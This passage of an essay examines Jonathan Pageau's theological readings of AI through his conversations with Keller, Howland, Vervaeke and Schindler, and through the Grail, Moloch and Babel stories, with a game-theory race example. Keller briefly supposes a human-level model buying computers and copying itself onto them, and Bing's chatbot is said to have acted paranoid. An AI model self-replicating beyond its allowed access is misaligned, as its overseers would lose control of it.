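Keller explained that a network in training produces an output, which at first is garbage. The software measures how far this is from the expected output, divides the error among the network's layers and corrects each of them slightly. After enough rounds, a network that has seen 100 million images can find the cat in a new one. Keller mentioned that people also rate the answers they get from Google. Pageau thought this meant the intelligence was still coming from humans, because they supply what he called the care, the judgement that this is good and that is bad.

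Keller replied with the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. In one version of the training, he said, two simulated players began with random moves, and the models learned from the moves that won until they were better than people. Pageau answered that the models were still experimenting towards winning the game. Keller didn't think this set machines apart, because people also get their error signals from outside, from family, culture and religion.

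Keller was right about skill, because no human supplied the moves that AlphaGo discovered. The example doesn't refute Pageau's point about goals, but Keller's reply weakens it, since nobody thinks a child is only an extension of the parents who taught it what to value. Pageau's best answer was that an infant is trying to live. Keller replied that neurons aren't trying to live either, only to reduce error. The two were talking past each other, much as Pageau and Kastrup had about China, because Keller was describing the parts and Pageau the whole child.

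They also disagreed about danger. Keller expected that within ten years a model as smart as a human would run on a computer his friend could afford, and that it could go on Amazon, buy a hundred more computers and copy itself onto them. Pageau asked why it would want to, and why people would want to build something that could supplant them. "Are we building a God?" he asked. Keller was calmer, saying that most people already live among others who are smarter, richer or more powerful. He expected very intelligent machines to pursue their own interests, as mathematicians do, and pointed out that nobody wakes up wanting to stamp out all the cats.

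The example of cats is less reassuring than he intended, because humans have wiped out many species they had nothing against. Pageau objected instead that people would certainly turn some AIs into weapons. He thought nuclear deterrence had worked partly because each side could recognise itself in the other, and doubted this would hold with a machine. Keller replied that a weapon doesn't need much intelligence to be deadly, and that existing arsenals could already destroy far more than the planet.

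Late in the conversation, Pageau compared the Beast's speaking image with the other great artefact in Revelation, the heavenly Jerusalem. This city comes down from heaven with a garden at its centre, and the kings of the nations bring their glory into it. There the artificial serves the natural. Peterson asked what would make a future like Jerusalem more likely, and thought it depended on the moral choices of individuals.

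Keller said the second image was worth working and fighting for. He found the Beast implausible because he thought greater intelligence would produce more variety, and a shiny thing telling everybody what to do was "the opposite of interesting intelligence". He also expected costs to fall until everyone had a personal AI that could strip out advertising and compare fifteen versions of a news story, much as the personal computer had taken computing away from corporate departments. Pageau answered that every increase in power brings both more access and more control. Keller had seen this happen with Amazon and Apple, which he said had opened markets to small sellers and programmers and then begun to control them.

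Keller also predicted that in five or ten years most people's best friends would be AIs. Pageau compared this to the story of the genie, who grants a wish whose implications the wisher never understood. Keller thought that a friend who always took your side would soon become boring. By the end, Pageau said he shared Keller's hopes for the long run, but that "we might have to go through hell before we get there."

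### The calf and the tabernacle

The following year, Pageau found an older version of the same contrast. Mosaic's *Artificial Intelligence and Idolatry in the Garden of Eden* (2023) recommended his conversation with Jacob Howland, a scholar of classical philosophy and provost of the University of Austin, that October. In The Symbolic World's *Technological Cannibalism*, Pageau compares the golden calf with the tabernacle, both of which the Israelites made in the desert. Aaron made the calf while Moses was up the mountain, and the people worshipped it as the god who had brought them out of Egypt. In the tabernacle, a portable sanctuary, gold, silver and bronze each had their place in an order directed towards God. Howland added that the gold in the calf was jewellery from Egypt and had been intended for the tabernacle.

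If the same gold could go into either, idolatry depends on what people make a thing for. Neither man opposed technology. Pageau gave medicine and crutches as examples of good technology and reminded Howland that Jesus was the son of a craftsman.

Pageau used the garments of skin to explain that even good technology has a drawback. With a lighter, he can make fire far more easily than his ancestors could, but if he loses it in a Quebec forest he will probably freeze. He told the story of Cain the same way. Cain, alienated from God, founds the first city to protect himself, and God later redeems what Cain began by turning it into the tabernacle and the temple. Howland worried about reading and writing because students were already using ChatGPT to write their essays, and professors were using it to write their lectures.

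Pageau also developed the argument about care that he had put to Keller. In the film *The Matrix*, machines use human beings as batteries. He thought AI companies were instead farming human judgement, both from everyone who picks out traffic lights to prove they aren't a robot and from badly paid workers who label appalling material all day so that software can learn to catch it. This part of his case is plainly true and doesn't depend on theology. His prediction that ChatGPT would decay as it trained on its own output has held up less well, since the models have kept improving even as the web has filled with machine-written text.

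Pageau also answered Keller's hope for an AI in every pocket. He argued that if a few people control AI, they will use it to control everyone else. If everybody has it, terrorists will have it as well, and frightened governments will impose control anyway. In Revelation the Beast kills the whore who rides it, which Pageau read as control turning on the licence that technology had encouraged. He could see no other outcome, and Howland reluctantly agreed. But that follows only if states have no other response to a dangerous technology. They restrict explosives and pathogens without watching everybody constantly, so this outcome is a risk rather than a certainty. The two men's remedies were small by comparison: church, family, friendship and schools where people meet in person.

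### Where Vervaeke and Pageau part

Ken Lowry, who runs the channel Climbing Mount Sophia, then brought Pageau together with Vervaeke and the Catholic philosopher DC Schindler. They spoke in early 2024, about ten months after Vervaeke published a video essay on AI, and Pageau (2024) posted the discussion on 9 March as *The Ontology of Artificial Intelligence*.

Vervaeke called language models a pantomime of intelligence because they draw on the relevance that humans have already built into language and the internet, and don't care whether what they produce is true. His evidence was that they could score near the top on a law exam but fail to write a good school essay in philosophy. That example is now dated, but his main argument doesn't depend on it. He argued that a machine would have to care about truth to correct its own self-deceptions, and that it would have to be autopoietic to care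 about anything. In 2022 he had insisted on autopoiesis as the condition for agency.

He did not rule out such a machine. If people decided to build one, he wanted them to raise it as they would raise children, and to orient it towards what is true, good and beautiful rather than towards human wishes. "Align them to God," he said, and then we need not worry about how they will treat us. He called the machines he hoped for Silicon Sages, partly to discourage anyone from treating them as gods.

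Pageau suspected that "something like mammon" was really driving AI, because companies were rushing ahead for fear of coming last. Even Elon Musk, who had called OpenAI extremely dangerous, had then built a rival. Pageau also thought that anything humans make can only be a derivative of their own consciousness, so it was wrong to compare AI to children. And he feared idolatry. His daughter had received a Quebec government survey asking whether students would tell their problems to an AI counsellor, which was supposed to be free of human prejudice.

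Pageau thought these worries were connected. In his view, people who place a machine above themselves unknowingly give power to its owners, who serve mammon. This is again the image of the Beast, in which the agent he fears is behind the chatbot. A sceptic could accept all of this as a description of competition and treat mammon as a metaphor.

Vervaeke agreed about the competitive pressure and the danger of idolatry, but he disputed that warnings were reaching nobody, since people inside the companies were listening to him. He also defended the comparison with children, saying that people make their children too, both biologically and culturally. Fixed rules would fail to control a machine that could transcend itself, he argued, so mentoring was the only option left. He thought the machines' failures would become expensive enough to make developers want wiser ones. Pageau doubted that anything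 built for profit and enormous reach would turn out to be a sage. He said that in the traditions he knew, the wise are nearly invisible, and people who do notice them often want to kill them. Vervaeke replied that if machines could far surpass people in intelligence, they might also surpass them in care and humility.

Pageau then compared language models to divination. The ancients threw objects and interpreted the random result. As he understood training, a model repeatedly generates random material and people sort the good from the bad, until the model gives access to patterns that run through human language. He feared that "we'll catch something without knowing what we're catching", and recalled how Microsoft's Bing chatbot had behaved like a paranoid former partner. Vervaeke took this seriously, but replied that the Greeks had distinguished divination, which they cultivated with reverence,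 from sorcery, which they condemned. Schindler said that a sorcerer tries to use higher powers and ends up being used, while a diviner tries to listen.

Schindler brought out the deepest disagreement. He said that acting intelligently is different from being intelligent, and that a living thing has a unity that comes before its parts. Living things pass this unity on to their offspring, he argued, whereas a maker can only put parts together. Vervaeke answered that aeroplanes really fly, although evolution never produced them. Schindler agreed that they fly but asked whether anyone could make a bird, including whatever it is like to be one. Vervaeke suspected him of assuming that life has some secret ingredient. He thought that science was beginning to explain how a system can organise itself into a whole that then governs its parts, and that researchers were already working on artificial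 systems of this kind.

Pageau sided with Schindler and said most directly that unity "is given it cannot be made". He and Vervaeke agreed that present language models depend on human minds and care about nothing. They disagreed about whether people could ever build a machine that did care. Vervaeke gave a qualified yes, and suggested that he and Pageau might simply have conflicting intuitions.

Pageau's principle is too broad to settle this, however. He applied it to cars as well, saying that the purpose that gathers the parts into a car is already given before anyone starts to build. If every whole gets its unity from above, a machine might too, and it would be no more "made" than a child is. He also agreed with Vervaeke that agency runs through all levels, from the cells of a body to a society, which makes it harder to deny agency to machines. The difference he could point to was that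 people who meet to play basketball know why they have come together. With AI, he said, its builders were creating the most powerful body that had ever existed, and "nobody knows what it is we're trying to catch".

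## Babel, sacrifice and the purpose of AI, 2025 to 2026

Pageau and Vervaeke returned to AI in June 2025, at the end of a conversation that first appeared on the Transfigured podcast. They had already talked for an hour and a half about spirits, including team spirit and whether any spirit exists outside human minds. In his description of *What Is Spirit?*, Pageau (2025) says that they explore "what's really going on with AI, angels, and the spirit of community". The description lists topics but no conclusions, so it shows only that he still grouped AI with angels.

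In 2024 he had worried that nobody knew what the builders of AI were trying to catch. By spring 2026 his question had changed, and he called his lecture "Whom Does AI Serve?"

### Four stories at Ralston College

Pageau gave the lecture in Savannah, Georgia, on 9 May 2026, at a one-day symposium with the psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist and the physicist Stephen Wolfram. In Ralston College's *AI and the Battle for the Soul* (2026), the hosts call the symposium their most urgent event to date. They released his lecture on 23 July. According to Ralston College's *AI and the Battle for the Soul with Jonathan Pageau* (2026), he used the stories of Prometheus, the Holy Grail, Moloch and the Tower of Babel to argue that, besides asking what AI can do, people have to ask what they want the power for, what they will sacrifice to get it and what their inventions reveal about them.

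The college's summary doesn't match a lesson to each story, but Pageau told the Grail and Moloch stories again in June and had discussed Babel in 2022. That leaves Prometheus, the Titan who steals fire from the gods and gives it to humans. The college lists Aeschylus's *Prometheus Bound* among the works Pageau mentioned. In the play, Prometheus, chained to a rock on Zeus's orders, boasts that he also taught people numbers, writing, medicine, metalworking and the reading of omens. The Watchers in the Book of Enoch teach a similar range of arts, and Pageau himself compared language models to divination in 2024.

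But Prometheus is an awkward figure for a warning about technology. Enoch condemns the Watchers, whereas Aeschylus mostly sympathizes with Prometheus, who stole fire for human beings and pitied them when Zeus wanted to wipe them out. Prometheus says he also gave people blind hope, which stopped them from foreseeing their doom, and this gift would suit a lecture on AI at least as well as fire does.

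### Whom the Grail serves

In June, Pageau spoke at a conference of the Alliance for Responsible Citizenship (ARC), an organisation that Peterson helped to found. Video Highlight's *You'll stop using ChatGPT after listening to this*, a machine-made summary, outlines the talk but does not give his exact words. Pageau began with Albert the Great, the thirteenth-century theologian who, in legend, built a talking bronze head, and then turned to Balin, a knight at King Arthur's court.

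In Thomas Malory's version, Balin kills a man while a guest at the Grail castle. The king attacks him for it, and Balin, whose sword has broken, grabs a holy lance without asking what it is for and wounds the king. The castle collapses and the surrounding country becomes a wasteland. Pageau took the Grail to stand for abundance and the lance for power, the two things people want from technology.

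Arthur's knights later search for the Grail, but Pageau thought finding it mattered less than asking the right question, "Whom does the grail serve?" The question goes back to Chrétien de Troyes, a twelfth-century French poet. His hero Perceval sees the Grail go past at supper and says nothing, because somebody has taught him that it's rude to talk too much. He learns afterwards that asking would have healed the wounded king.

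In Chrétien, the question of whom the grail serves is about who eats from it, and the answer is the king's old father, who lives on the single wafer it holds. Pageau uses the question to ask about allegiance. The two versions can have different answers for AI, since a chatbot may help many people while one company controls it. Pageau's suspicion that AI serves mammon concerns the company and doesn't show that users get nothing. He had also told Howland that medicine was a good use of technology.

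At ARC he also pointed out that many leaders of technology companies warn that AI could do terrible harm, yet go on building it. He thought this contradiction cast doubt on whom they were really serving. He used his third story to explain the pressure on them.

### Moloch, with and without a demon

In the Hebrew Bible, Moloch is the god to whom some parents burn their children. Allen Ginsberg used the name in his poem *Howl* (1956) for what he hated about industrial America. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, took it from Ginsberg for his essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Ralston College lists both the poem and the essay among Pageau's references.

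Alexander uses "Moloch" to name what happens when competition forces people to give up something they all value. He imagines a thousand fish farms on one lake. Each pollutes the water a little, and filters would keep it clean, but an owner who switches off the filter saves its whole cost and suffers only a thousandth of the damage. One owner after another does so until they are all worse off. Alexander doesn't believe in a literal demon, but he likes Ginsberg's image because treating the system as an agent shows how unlike an agent it is, since nobody in it wants the result.

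According to Video Highlight's outline, Pageau uses similar game theory to describe AI as an escalation trap in which people sacrifice jobs and mental health because they fear China will get ahead.

In a simple example of the trap, two developers, A and B, each decide whether to test a new system cautiously or release it fast. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better. Each pair lists A's payoff first, then B's.

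| | B is cautious | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A is fast** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is cautious, A gets 3 from caution and 4 from speed. If B is fast, A gets 0 from caution and 1 from speed. So A does better by going fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both go fast and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been cautious.

This answers part of Pageau's charge against the technology leaders. A developer in this position can sincerely warn that the race is dangerous and want everybody to slow down, but still go fast. The developer may also be greedy or dishonest, but the contradiction between words and conduct doesn't prove it.

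### What a spirit would add

Once the payoffs are fixed, the example's result follows from two developers each doing what is best for itself, so adding a spirit such as Moloch wouldn't change the prediction.

Pageau's question still has some relevance, because the payoffs depend on what the developers value. Suppose they cared less about winning, so that going fast against a cautious rival was worth only 2. Caution would then be the best reply to caution, because 3 is more than 2, while speed would remain the best reply to speed. Mutual caution and mutual speed would both be stable, and the result would depend on what each developer expected from the other. A shared religion, a professional code or a long friendship could change how much people value winning. "Mammon" is a reasonable name for a culture in which winning is worth 4, though a sociologist could describe the same culture without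 supposing that Mammon wants anything.

Unlike the table, Pageau's version includes the victim of a sacrifice, who need not be one of the players. Alexander's trap is bad because the players themselves regret where they end up. If both developers became enormously rich by going fast, they would not be in a trap in Alexander's sense, but workers might still lose their livelihoods and teenagers their peace of mind. The biblical comparison fits this case well because the children who were burned did not choose to be sacrificed.

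It's less clear how anyone could tell a trap from an agent. Suppose a government imposes a penalty of 2 on any developer that goes fast. Caution now yields more than speed, by 3 to 2 against a cautious rival and by 0 to minus 1 against a fast one, so both developers slow down and the problem is over. If something in the system wanted the sacrifice, one might expect it to look for another way in, perhaps through a country without the penalty. Real races do sometimes behave like this. But companies employ lobbyists and lawyers to look for loopholes, so even clever adaptation would be weak evidence for a demon.

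Alexander and Pageau also want different remedies. Alexander hopes people will build a superintelligent AI that shares human values and is strong enough to end such competition everywhere. He calls it a Gardener and is happy to describe it as a god. In Petersonsphere's *I Hope People Are Confused When They Say This*, however, a speaker the transcript doesn't identify says that great power doesn't make something a god, even in the pagan sense, because a god is more like a king. The speaker adds that materialists tend to confuse power with authority.

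At ARC, Pageau admitted that he did not know how societies could escape the trap. He recommended that people work out whom they serve and look after their memory, skills, relationships and prayer. He wanted schools to form whole human beings through the arts and community life, and he dismissed escaping to another planet or merging with machines. This is decent advice for living through a race, but it does little to stop one, because in the first version of the example, a developer who alone has a change of heart goes from 1 to 0 and the rival goes from 1 to 4.

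### The tower

Genesis 11 begins with the whole earth speaking one language. A group of people settle on a plain and learn to bake bricks and use bitumen as mortar. They decide to build a city, with a tower reaching to the heavens, to make a name for themselves and avoid being scattered over the earth. God comes down to look. He says that nothing they plan will now be beyond them, and he confuses their language so that they can't understand one another. They scatter after all and stop building the city, which is named Babel, though there is no mention of the tower falling.

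In 2022, Townhead and Florence compared headless structures to Babel because of its instability. They thought a structure without a single unifying spirit would have no place in the eschaton, the end of history in Christian teaching, when God completes creation. Pageau replied that Babel's builders were trying to contain all of being in one system.

The two readings may only be describing different parts of the Babel story, though they seem to find opposite faults, with one tower having too little unity and the other attempting too much. The story begins with people who want everything under one name and ends with the same people unable to understand each other. On Pageau's account of wholes, the first leads to the second because unity has to come from above, and a system that tries to supply its own will eventually break into pieces.

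Many others also applied the story to AI. Newport's *The Pope vs. Silicon Valley* quotes Pope Leo XIV's 2026 encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, in which he asks everyone to abandon "yet another Tower of Babel" and build up the common good instead. Tech Policy Press' *The Pope Found Babel in AI. Here's What Rabbis Saw* cites Jonathan Sacks, the former British chief rabbi, who read Babel as the Bible's first criticism of empire. Empire, in his view, tries to impose one order, one language and one name on people who differ. Pageau's reading is similar, but he objects to creatures trying to do without God, while Sacks was defending human variety.

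The article applies the Babel story to the ownership of AI. It estimates that two governments, half a dozen companies and a handful of individuals hold most of the computing power, money and talent behind AI, and argues that a single tower bearing so few names is unstable. That is a serious concentration of power, but these owners are competing to build several towers, not the single tower of Genesis.

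In *Babel versus Nehemiah*, Stump says that bricks and mortar are not the problem in the Babel story. He jokes that making a name for ourselves could be the mission statement of most start-ups, and he had ChatGPT write an investor pitch for the tower's builders that lists divine judgment among the risks.

Babel and Moloch are difficult to use together as advice. Moloch requires at least two rivals, and the obvious way to stop them is to put somebody in charge of both. That can lead to Babel, where one project takes charge of everything, and the obvious cure for Babel is to break the project up, which brings the rivals back. Alexander's Gardener would stop Moloch by taking charge of everything, which would create a Babel.

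Pageau's model offers a way between them. He thinks a good whole leaves the smaller identities inside it intact, as the kings in Revelation bring their own glory into the heavenly Jerusalem. The penalty in the example is a modest case, since it requires an authority above both developers but one that only has to stop them from racing. A person can prefer this to a Gardener without sharing Pageau's theology. Whether rival states would accept even this limited authority is a political question that the story of Babel doesn't help answer.

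### VanderKlay

Four days before the Ralston lecture, VanderKlay (2026) released *Jonathan Pageau*, a 76-minute podcast episode about his old conversation partner. The episode is subtitled "The Prophet of Verticality", and its notes do not mention AI.

The subject came up on VanderKlay's podcast on 10 October 2026, in an episode called "Can Rules Save the World?". In the excerpt on Pod Engine's *Paul VanderKlay's Podcast* page, a speaker who is partly summarising someone else says that a rule cannot specify when it applies. That would take a second rule, which would need a third, and so on without end. The speaker adds that robots and AI strictly follow their code, but "you can't code the world".

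This is a good objection to the AI of forty years ago, when programmers tried to write down all the knowledge a machine would need. Language models learn from examples and can handle many situations that nobody wrote a rule for. The regress is still a problem for anyone hoping to make a model safe with a list of principles, because the model has to interpret each principle in new cases. Vervaeke's case for mentoring machines rested on a similar doubt about fixed rules.

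The excerpt doesn't identify the speaker or mention Pageau. Without the text of a talk by VanderKlay on AI, it would be guesswork to say whether he accepts Pageau's reading or what he would ask churches to do.

### Invention or invocation

Paul Kingsnorth, an English novelist who was a pagan before he became Orthodox, goes further than Pageau. He discussed his book *Against the Machine* in an interview on The Russell Moore Show. Christianity Today's *Paul Kingsnorth on the Dark Powers Behind AI*, the programme's own account of the interview, summarises his view of the internet as "a giant Ouija board" and of AI as an invocation rather than an invention.

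"Invocation" is a stronger word than Pageau's "catch" because it implies that somebody is there to answer. The Ouija board is weak evidence for that, since psychologists say the messages come from the players, who move the pointer slightly without noticing. A chatbot resembles the board in this respect, because it is trained on human writing and tells an engineer that it is a person when he expects it to be one.

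Ryan Barton, a Christian who was then executive director of the Vervaeke Foundation, had already answered Christians who see dark powers in AI. Talking to Vervaeke in about 2023, before Kingsnorth's book came out, he criticized the habit of explaining AI by the Book of Revelation. In Petersonsphere's *A Courageous Response to the Theological Challenge of AI*, he says that Christians have tried to predict events from Revelation for 2,000 years and that their success rate is "absolutely zero". At eighteen he had belonged to a community whose leader expected Christ to return within five to fifty years, and probably nearer five. Some members put off starting careers, and he had known them long enough to see the damage. He feared that Christians who identified AI with the Beast would be equally passive and leave others to shape AI.

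Barton thought AI was more than an ordinary tool. He called the systems of the time a golem, a comparison he took from the technology critic Tristan Harris, and thought they might lead to something like another species. He shared much of Pageau's alarm and some of his vocabulary, but rejected the use of Revelation as a forecast. His objection applies to Pageau, who told Howland that he could see no outcome except the Beast turning on its rider. It applies only partly to Kingsnorth, since a person can believe that engineers are summoning something without claiming to know what happens next. That belief doesn't have to make people passive, and it gives them an excellent reason to stop the engineers.

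Vervaeke agreed with Barton about Revelation, but he also worried about Christians who insisted that a machine could never be intelligent in the way people are. He warned that if machines came to do everything people can do, and did it better, a church that still said they lacked something would become "ridiculous". Pageau's claim that unity is given and cannot be made is more careful than theirs, because it doesn't rule out a machine having any particular skill. But it avoids the problem Vervaeke described only because it makes no prediction about what machines will be able to do, so no machine, however capable, could be evidence against it.
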